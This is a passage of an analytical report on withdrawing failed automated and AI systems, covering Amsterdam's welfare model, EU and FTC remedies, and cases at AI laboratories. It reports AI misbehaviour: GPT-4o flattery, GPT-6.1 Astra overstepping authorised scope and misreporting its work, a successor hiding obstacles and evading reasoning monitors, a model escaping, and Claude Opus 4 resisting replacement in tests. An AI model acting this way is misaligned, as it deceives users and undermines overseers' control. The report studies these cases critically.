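The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in every row except the second, where Dutch applicants do worse. The city chose the measure in the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged.

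No adjustment could have equalised all four rows unless the model flagged nobody wrongly. The share of a group that the model flags wrongly equals the share it flags multiplied by its error rate among those flagged. For Dutch applicants, that is 34.58 per cent times 39.60 per cent, or 13.7 per cent. The share flagged wrongly also equals the share with nothing to investigate multiplied by their chance of being flagged. The figures imply that 53 per cent of Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 40 per cent of the others. If the first two rows were equal across the groups, the third would be too. The fourth row, the chance of being flagged with nothing to investigate, would then have to be higher for non-Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of them had nothing to investigate.

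When the city tried to correct the model, reducing bias by one definition increased it by another. Lighthouse Reports says this always happens, but that is too strong, since a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once.

The correction changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had warranted investigation, the city gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the reverse among people who had not warranted investigation. This weakened the link between a non-Western nationality and suspicion. On the same test, the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. However, the gap in the error rate among those flagged grew substantially. The gap between parents and non-parents, which the city hadn't examined, also widened.

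The city had also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. The next table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, same test | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

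### The live pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot began between March and June, depending on the source, and was over by September. This time the flags had consequences, and the bias reversed direction.

Pulitzer Center reports that the model flagged more applicants than before and was no better than a caseworker at finding those who needed a closer look. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, instead reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer wrongful flags, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is easier to check because they published their data and code. However, the city ran the calculations for the journalists, for privacy reasons, and couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

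Flags probably rose because the threshold was chosen on data in which half the cases were suspicious, which made it too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, a rate 22 per cent higher for women. Even a model that treated the sexes equally would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. So the journalists could be right that the pilot's results were biased, and the city could also be right that it couldn't tell whether the model itself was biased.

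In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He had made it conditional on the city ruling out unintended discrimination with certainty, which the city couldn't do. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city council backed the alderman in April 2024. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

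Certainty is an impossible standard, which no test of 1,600 applications could have met and the caseworkers would have failed too. Stopping the live pilot was still right, because the model had shown no clear advantage over the caseworkers, nobody could explain the new bias, and any further mistakes would have affected people short of money. The case for ending all development is weaker, because the team could have kept working on the model using past applications, as it had in the first test, without any effect on applicants.

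The weakest part of the city's response is its handling of the old method. The city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision".

### Nebraska's cancer registry

Poor performance can justify withdrawing a system even if it has harmed no one. Nebraska Medicine, a US hospital group, piloted an AI tool for its cancer registry, a database of diagnoses and treatments that researchers and health officials use to track the disease. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the group ended the pilot after the tool's accuracy peaked near 80 per cent.

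At 80 per cent accuracy, about one answer in five is wrong, and staff can't tell which ones without checking. If they check every entry against the patient's file, they do much of the work the tool was supposed to save. If they don't, the errors go into the registry. The same accuracy might be good enough for a tool that only decides which files a person reads first.

It also matters that the accuracy had stopped rising. A tool that has risen from 60 to 80 per cent in two months may deserve more time, but one that has stayed at 80 through several rounds of changes probably doesn't. Another hospital group, FMOL Health in Louisiana, ended its contract for a billing tool before launch after finding it far more complex to install than promised, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*.

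### Who can order a withdrawal

In both of these trials, the organisation using the system could withdraw it without asking anyone. That is usually the fastest route, and a manager at the waterworks could do the same unless the contract prevented it. The developer can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. A regulator that issued a permit can suspend it, as California did with Cruise. If there is no permit, the authorities have to rely on a more general law.

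Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, the provider initially chooses the remedy, but it must act "immediately" once it has reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the rules. The article also requires the provider to tell distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes, working with the user organisation if that organisation reported the danger.

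Under Article 79, national regulators can evaluate a system that may present such a danger. If they find that it breaks the Act, they can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 79* summary. The company has at most 15 working days to do so. If it doesn't do enough, the regulator can ban or restrict the system in its own country, or withdraw or recall it (*Article 79.5*, as copied on the compliance site myctrl.tools). The regulator must then notify the Commission and the other member states.

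Article 20 of the EU AI Act won't cover systems such as the chlorine controller until December 2027, but Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the site that publishes the Act's *Article 79*. A regulator can use Article 79 to order a withdrawal only after finding a breach, and the high-risk rules that a controller might breach don't apply yet. For now, the power is mainly useful against practices the Act already bans, such as social scoring.

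A controller might also meet every requirement and still overdose the water. Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* reproduces a separate procedure that lets the regulator require action against a high-risk system even if it complies with the Act. This provision is sensible because a company can complete all the required paperwork for a system that doesn't work.

### When the US government orders deletion

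The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has gone further than withdrawal and made companies destroy models. According to the FTC, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, told users it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on. But the feature was on by default for most users, and they couldn't turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum also used faces from their photos to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses, and it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

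A settlement that became final in 2021 required Everalbum to delete those photos, the face data it had collected without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The FTC wanted to stop the company from profiting from data it had obtained by deception, and didn't claim that the models made mistakes. If a company could keep the model and delete only the photos, it would have little reason to ask permission next time.

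From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of theft. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, that staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers, and that false matches were more likely in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. One stored image set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops in five days. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled in December 2023. It agreed not to use face recognition for security for five years, to delete the images and the models built from them, and to tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

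Deletion kept the images from being reused against the same customers. It played no part in ending the false accusations, because Rite Aid had stopped using the system three years before. The five-year ban was the safety remedy, because without it Rite Aid could have bought another system and made the same mistakes.

If the developer of the waterworks' dose model had trained it on another utility's records without permission, a regulator could order the model deleted even if it had never overdosed the water. But deleting the model would not fix a faulty filter, and investigators would have no model to replay. A regulator that wants both a penalty and an explanation should delay deletion until the investigation ends, or have someone independent hold a sealed copy until then.

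A company that deletes a model also loses less than it seems to, because its engineers still know how they built it and can train another on lawful data. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said its latest model already used none of the app's photos, and the company stayed in the face recognition business.

### What is left after the system has gone

A system may still affect people and organisations after it is withdrawn. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) gives that name to these lasting effects and describes six kinds. Past decisions may still be hurting people, such as someone who lost a benefit because of a wrong score. Staff may follow a routine that assumes the system is still running, or may have lost the skill to do the work themselves. The system's outputs may remain in the records as if they were facts. The public may have lost trust, and there may be no one responsible for putting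 things right.

Copied data are easy to overlook when a system is withdrawn. During the waterworks trial, the controller's doses were recorded in the same log as the operators' doses. If a developer later trains a new model on that log without separating the two sets of doses, the new model will learn to repeat the old one's mistakes. In a small public example, Amsterdam's Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

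Frimpong's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019 the tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a risk factor to pick out possibly fraudulent claims. A parliamentary inquiry found that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and in more than 1,600 cases child protection services removed children from their homes. The government resigned in January 2021. Later that year, long after the authority had stopped using the algorithm, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

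These consequences are well documented, but the algorithm caused only part of them. The authority often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small error, so a family chosen at random could have been ruined in the same way. In Frimpong's other example, Amazon dropped an experimental recruiting tool that had marked down CVs containing the word "women's". There is no public evidence of how the tool affected Amazon's recruiters afterwards, and Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting effect is an inference.

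### A protocol for decommissioning

*AI Debris* also sets out a protocol for retiring a system, with documents that an auditor could ask to see at each step.

| Step | What the organisation does | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Records the reason for withdrawal and who approved it | A signed memo about the four overdoses |
| 1 | Freezes the record of outputs and resulting decisions | Every dose, alarm and manual takeover |
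| 2 | Compares the intended use with the actual use | Whether operators left it running in floods |
| 3 | Reviews incidents and near misses | The overdoses and any late alarms |
| 4 | Checks other data for contamination | Labels for the controller's doses in the log |
| 5 | Looks for routines that still assume the system exists | Shift instructions and screen layouts |
| 6 | Tests whether staff can do the work without it | A supervised week of manual dosing |
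| 7 | Looks for lost trust and unresolved harm | Complaints from customers |
| 8 | Lets people challenge past decisions | A contact for anyone who felt ill |
| 9 | Names someone responsible for what remains | The head of treatment, by name |
| 10 | Makes the repairs and tracks them | New instructions, refresher training |
| 11 | Tells the public what failed and what has changed | A notice to customers |
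| 12 | Archives the lessons and uses them in later contracts | A preservation clause for the next trial |

Some of these steps would take an hour for a chlorine controller, but steps 7 and 8 could take months for a system like Smart Check, because staff would have to trace the applicants it wrongly flagged and find out whether their payments were late. Those applicants shouldn't have to wait until the first seven steps are finished, so an organisation should start on urgent claims at once.

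Frimpong reports no test of the protocol, and the two examples only illustrate the problems it is meant to solve. So we don't know whether it reduces harm or how much it costs. Several public bodies could test it on systems they are retiring anyway, and an outside auditor could check a year later for leftovers they missed.

The protocol also asks an organisation to record the evidence that would most help someone sue it. Frimpong recognises this and expects few organisations to adopt the protocol voluntarily. Those with the least to hide will be the most willing, so large customers or regulators would have to require it, with some legal protection for honest disclosure.

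The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers the same subject more briefly in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Under item Govern 1.7, organisations should have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely, without creating new risks or making the organisation less trustworthy. In the accompanying playbook, NIST warns against deleting models indiscriminately, because later investigations may need them. It suggests working out in advance how long to store a retired model, which other systems depend on it and how to move to a replacement. The advice on storing models fills a gap in Frimpong's protocol, which keeps the system's outputs but doesn't mention keeping a copy that can run.

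*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes NIST's advice that development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner" if severe harm is happening, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present. The pause should last until people can manage the risks well enough. Each organisation still has to decide what counts as severe.

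### Models that nobody can recall

All these procedures assume that somebody controls the system. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model. The developer can take down the original files, warn users and stop issuing updates, but none of this disables the copies. In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its page on Hugging Face. Other users had copies, and a mirror is available on the same site.

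Legal orders can't fully withdraw a model either once its weights are public. If a regulator ordered the developer to recall the model, or the FTC ordered the developer to delete it, thousands of strangers would still have the weights. Authorities can act against a known business that uses the model, such as a waterworks, but they can't find every private user. A developer that publishes weights should therefore test the model before release on the assumption that it can't be withdrawn later.

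Publishing a model does let investigators run it without the developer's permission, which METR and Redwood Research could not do with the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Customers who depend on a published model can also keep using it after the developer closes down.

### The cost of withdrawal

The effect of withdrawing a whole system depends on how much people rely on it. Baptist Health South Florida dropped an AI guide to its services that fewer than 100 patients a month were using, so few people will have missed it. Gamble reports in *Inside Job* that Nebraska Medicine's 25 or more in-house AI tools have added the equivalent of 31 hospital beds. If that estimate is right, switching them all off after a fault in one would leave some patients waiting for a bed.

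The old method also fails, and people tend to overlook its failures because they are used to them. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks in the Pulitzer Center story why we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents. One good answer is that a model applies the same mistake to everyone it scores, while caseworkers differ and can correct one another. Another is that new systems have short records. Even so, the old method should be examined too.

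At the waterworks, manual dosing leads to about 10 overdoses in 10,000 hours, and the controller with the sensor check had a rate of 5 in replay. If 5 is the true rate, keeping that controller switched off leads to about four more overdoses a year than running it would. But the true rate could be as high as 24, in which case running it would lead to about twelve more a year than manual dosing. The waterworks therefore needs to find out which figure is closer to the true rate.

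## What do AI laboratories do with a model that has failed?

An AI laboratory that withdraws a model may interrupt the work of millions of people, including businesses that have built the model into their products, whereas the waterworks' return to manual dosing affects one town. Laboratories therefore look for milder responses first. They have many options because they control how every request is handled when a model runs on their own servers.

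In September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues listed 20 possible responses to a failed model, in five groups. Little depended on the withdrawn models they could cite at the time. Microsoft had shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic messages, and Meta had taken down Galactica after three days because it made things up.

| Group | Examples | When it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block certain people, or admit only approved customers | A few people are misusing the model |
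| Limits on frequency | Cap prompts per hour, calls to outside software, or the number of applications | The harm grows with the volume of output |
| Limits on abilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take in, stop it setting its own sub-goals | One ability causes the trouble |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes work, cut off web browsing, offer a narrower version | The model is safe for some jobs only |
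| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut the power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review approves | The cause is unknown, or milder limits have failed |

A laboratory can combine these measures. For example, it might take tools away from ordinary customers but let outside auditors keep full access. Only one of the 20 measures, barring the model's return until an independent review approves it, gives an outsider the final decision.

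Laboratories have to do most of the work before anything goes wrong, as one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios illustrates. At one in the morning, a model starts giving answers unrelated to people's questions. Once users have marked 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off most customers. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the leader of the team on duty consults the response plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

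That works only because somebody has already set the limit, written the plan and given the team leader the authority. The paper also recommends drills, and contracts in which customers accept that the developer may restrict the model. Contracts that promise a minimum uptime need an exception for emergencies, or the developer will be under pressure to switch a dangerous model back on. Any partner company that holds a copy of the weights should have to follow the same decisions.

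The scenario also shows how hard it is to choose a good limit. Only about a tenth of the bad answers reach a person who could mark them. If the 3 per cent limit is a share of all answers, it takes effect when about 30 per cent of them are already wrong.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI had to reverse a change to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's full account. ("Sycophancy" here means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.)

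To update a model, OpenAI starts with a base model, already trained on a large body of text, and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, several signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. People often like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

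Before the launch, the new version did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and did not name flattery as the problem. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It weighed the good results against the testers' unease and launched the update.

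OpenAI put too much trust in the results of its trials with users. Those trials rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well in the trials because of that fault. The waterworks would make the same mistake if it checked the filter using the filter's own readings.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched the early results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

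The faulty version was therefore in use for up to five days. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Users reported that the chatbot supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI did not estimate how many people had received such answers.

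Once OpenAI recognised the problem, it responded well. It quickly made a partial fix and then rolled the model back, which could work because the restored version predated the fault. But OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test, so the company had little basis for judging how much the older version flattered people.

In its review, the company promised that behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability could block a launch, even if nobody could measure them precisely and the user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce small updates with their known limitations. It had not announced this update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

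The first statement, published on 29 April, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. The software developer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin", but he thought the longer review, published three days later, resembled a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI stopped a model before release. On 28 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. OpenAI confirmed this, according to The Irish Times.

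GPT-6.1 Astra failed internal tests of whether it kept to what the user had authorised and reported its work honestly. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing the Journal, reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. It did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and it was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

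Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had also improved on "laziness", the habit of stopping before the work is done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. The two results may well be connected, because an agent trained to keep going may look for a way round a barrier that would stop one that gives up easily.

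Dishonest reporting makes overstepping more dangerous. If an agent goes beyond its task and reports this, the user can correct it, but if it leaves the extra actions out of its report, somebody has to find them in the logs.

The decision fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o episode, since OpenAI gave more weight to a behavioural fault than to better performance. Jain explained the decision in public, but the press reports do not identify who made it or mention whether the board's safety committee took part. Gulf News reports that this was a different model from the one whose escape onto the internet had led OpenAI to pause some training earlier that month.

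*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not make that decision. OpenAI loses money when it holds a model back, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. A competitor might also release a model with similar faults. One costly decision is good evidence that OpenAI took these results seriously, but weak evidence of what the company will do when the results are less clear or it is further behind its competitors.

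GPT-6 Astra, meanwhile, stayed on sale. On the day of the cancellation, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra overstepped its limits more often in tests than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. It also carried out cyberattacks at much higher rates in simulations. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra had described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Both can be right, because the tests were different. If the institute's results are a better guide to real use, though, a new model could match GPT-6 Astra and still not be safe enough.

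### The model beneath the cancelled one

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but kept the base model, which it will use for future versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company planned to look for the root cause of the failures and to use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

"GPT-6.1 Astra" is the name of one finished set of weights, and OpenAI can produce other sets by training the same base differently. Retraining the base is a sensible repair if the fault came from the later training. For example, if reinforcement learning had rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any means, engineers could retrain the base with different rewards. If the fault was already in the base, the next version may inherit it, and further training may only hide it. The cancellation alone does not show at which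 stage the fault arose.

A replacement can also appear quickly. *GPT-6 Astra*, an outside commentary written before the cancellation, claims that 6.1 already existed and that OpenAI could train such a model largely within a week. If so, OpenAI lost some sales and missed a launch by dropping it, but didn't lose much training time.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after OpenAI cancelled the previous release. Given OpenAI's stated plan, it probably uses the same base as the cancelled model. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the main findings from its system card. On most alignment tests, the model and a smaller one released with it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System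 Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception".

This is close to one of the faults that stopped 6.1. It may be much milder, but the findings Mowshowitz quotes compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, not with the cancelled 6.1, so they can't show how much of the fault OpenAI removed. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks this kind of monitoring has, or soon will have, little value where it matters.

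O'Brien and colleagues imagined a more cautious response to a worse fault. In their scenario, a model that gives unrelated answers turns out to have been secretly taking computing power from other copies of itself. The company withdraws the model, cancels further training, and doesn't go back to any earlier model until it knows whether that model has the same tendency.

When a laboratory announces that it has cancelled a model, it should therefore also disclose what it will build on the same base and whether its staff still use the cancelled model. Internal use matters because an unreleased model can do harm outside the company, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

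### Keeping or deleting the weights

The laboratory also has to decide what to do with the failed version's weights. The most familiar reason to keep them is that investigators need them to rerun and study the model.

Laboratories can also keep a failed model to check new tests against it. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery only after it had withdrawn an update that made its model flatter users. If it kept that update, it can run the new tests on it to see whether they would have caught the fault. A test that gives the update a good score fails to detect the flattery, which would be much harder to discover without the update.

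Keeping the weights also lets the laboratory reverse a mistake. Investigators may discover months later that the scaffolding, not the model, was at fault. Customers may also need the old model for work that its replacement does badly.

The argument for deleting a failed model is that it could be stolen or misused, and the laboratory can't withdraw a stolen copy. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, people use one company's leaked model to break through the filters on a second company's more capable model. A stolen model can therefore be more dangerous than its own capabilities suggest. The company's own future managers, under commercial pressure, could also put a stored model back into use without repairing it.

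But deleting one version removes less of this danger than it seems to, because a laboratory that keeps the base model, the training data and the training methods can make something very similar again, perhaps within a week. A thief who can reach the laboratory's storage may also find the base model there. To remove the danger, the laboratory would have to delete the base model and every version made from it, and so give up a whole line of products.

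Deleting only the failed version would destroy the best evidence and leave most of the risk. The laboratory should therefore usually keep the weights in sealed custody and let investigators run them. Deletion makes more sense if the last stage of training gave the model a dangerous ability that the base model lacks, and the laboratory doubts it can prevent the weights from being stolen. Even then, the laboratory should wait until the investigation is over.

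### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

Anthropic has made the most detailed public promise on this subject. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), it committed to keeping the weights of every model it has released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model when retiring it. Staff ask the model about its development and use, and record any preferences it has about future models. The company keeps the answers and its own analysis with the weights, but did not commit to acting on the preferences.

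Anthropic gives four reasons for treating retirement this carefully. One is that some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable. OpenAI discovered this in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and had to bring the old model back for paying customers within days. Another is that researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.

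The third reason is safety. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took harmful actions when it had no ethical option. Anthropic is training its models to respond better to such situations, and thinks making real retirements less alarming may also help.

The company reports no test of whether its promise has that effect. Evidence from model forensics gives some reason to doubt that it does, since sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often a model used blackmail. Researchers could test this directly by telling some copies of a model that the company will keep their weights and telling others that it will delete them, then counting the harmful actions in each group.

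The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is the welfare of the models. They might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects. One objection, in a discussion on Mowshowitz's blog, is that a current model is "a stateless bag of floating point numbers" that companies copy and end a billion times a day. On this view, keeping the file can't benefit anyone. A reply compares such models with people who have permanent amnesia and can't form new memories. Most people would agree that those patients' welfare matters, so a lack of lasting memory doesn't settle whether a model's welfare matters, though the comparison doesn't show that models have experiences.

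The interviews are harder to defend as evidence. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were mostly neutral about its retirement and included requests for a standard interview procedure and more support for users who would miss a model. Anthropic provided both. But a calm answer reveals little if the company has trained the model to accept retirement calmly. Anthropic acknowledges that the setting can bias the responses, as can the model's trust in the company and its belief that the interview is genuine.

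Other critics wanted Anthropic to go further. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the promise as more than he had seen from any other laboratory, but wanted practical ways for people to keep using old models. Anthropic says the cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the article questioned this, since OpenAI offers on the order of 100 models to developers. Another suggested restarting old models from time to time. Commenters disagreed about whether that would save much money, because it is unclear how much of the cost comes from serving millions of users and how much from maintaining an old system.

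Anthropic later went beyond its original promise for one model, Claude Opus 3. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. In its interview, the model had expressed an interest in sharing its thoughts outside conversations with users. Staff suggested a blog, and the model agreed. Anthropic planned to review the model's essays but not edit them, and to post them weekly for at least three months. It made no similar promise for other models. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* treats the blog as another case of the company presenting software as a person.

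Opus 3 had not failed, and Anthropic kept it available because users and researchers liked it. Anthropic's promise to keep model weights is less reliable for a model that fails. If Anthropic stopped a model before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the promise would cover it only if staff had already made significant use of it. The promise doesn't include training checkpoints or the software needed to run old weights, and investigators may need both. It also includes no plan for the weights if the company closes. Anthropic could cheaply fill the most important gap by promising to keep any model involved in a serious incident, released or not.

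### What outsiders can and can't check

The laboratories publish most about models they release and least about those they stop.

| Case | What the laboratory made public | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Dates, changes in training, the testers' doubts and new release rules | The test results, and whether later launches followed the rules |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Remarks to reporters about the kinds of test it failed | Its scores, and whether staff still use it |
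| GPT-6 Astra | A long system card, including tests by outside groups | Whether the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it |
| Claude Opus 3 | The reasons for its treatment, extracts from its interview, its essays | Whether the extracts are representative, and whether the stored weights are complete |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users about its coding work. It also covers evaluations by the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI models. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings, and recorded the change in a public log.

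Some important claims rest on tests that only the company has seen. *Path to Astra* reports that, in OpenAI's own retrospective testing, the safeguards it used for public models would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That could well be true. But if OpenAI tested those safeguards only on recorded transcripts, it could find out which actions they would have blocked but not what the agents would have tried next. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI ran the test and, ideally, repeat it.

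OpenAI had already tested GPT-6.1 Astra, so it could publish the same kinds of results that it published for GPT-6 Astra. Readers could then compare the cancelled version with the ones before and after it. Companies might respond to a demand for these results by cancelling models quietly, and some details could help people misuse a later version built on the same base. But a short table of scores on staying within scope and reporting honestly would reveal little that helps with misuse, and readers could use it to check whether GPT-6.2 Astra had fixed the fault.

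## What must be shown before a failed system returns to use?

Suppose the developer of the chlorine controller has added the sensor check and a stricter dose limit for clear water, and wants to reconnect the controller to the pump. The waterworks wants this too, because manual dosing takes its operators' time. Both will be tempted to accept weak evidence, so they should agree on what evidence would be enough before they see any results.

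| Condition | At the waterworks |
|---|---|
| Investigators can explain the cause | They can make the overdoses appear and disappear in replay by changing one component |
| The remedy prevents the old failure and copes with new ones | The repaired controller passes replays of all four overdoses and a set of invented faults |
| Someone other than the repairer checks | An engineer from another utility runs the tests and invents some of the faults |
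| Exposure grows in stages | The controller displays doses without giving them, then runs one treatment line by day, then one line around the clock, then the whole works |
| People fix the stopping criteria in advance | A signed page gives the number of overdoses that ends each stage and names who will switch the controller off |

The first stage is inexpensive and almost free of risk, but only the later stages test how the controller responds to the results of its own decisions. During the first stage, operators set the real doses, so the sensor measures water that they have treated.

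### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. When the nose points steeply upwards, the engine housings add lift, which makes the nose rise more easily. Under safety rules, the control column must become harder to pull as an aircraft gets closer to stalling. To meet this requirement, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

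MCAS came on without any command from the pilots when they were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. If the pilots corrected this and the sensor reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

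On 29 October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave readings about 21 degrees off. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before and landed safely after switching off the motor that moves the stabiliser.

Boeing began to redesign the software. In the meantime, the FAA let the MAX keep flying and issued an order reminding pilots how to switch off the motor. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after take-off. The crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser back by hand. The motor then came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again,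 and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after most other countries had done so.

Boeing kept MCAS but limited what it could do. The new version compares the readings from both sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and it can't push the nose down further than the pilots can correct by pulling the column.

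In November 2019 Jim Marko, a manager at Canada's aviation regulator, emailed his counterparts abroad to argue for removing MCAS from the MAX. European regulators later found in flight tests that the aircraft was stable without MCAS, but it would not have met the rule on control forces. The European finding also supports the redesign, because if pilots can safely finish a flight without MCAS, the software can shut down when its sensors disagree.

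The tests also found a failure that had played no part in either crash, so replaying the crashes would not have exposed it. In June 2019, FAA pilots simulated a fault in a flight control computer. The fault moved the stabiliser, and at least one pilot took too long to recover. Until then, only one of the aircraft's two flight control computers had controlled the system at a time, so Boeing changed the software to make them check each other.

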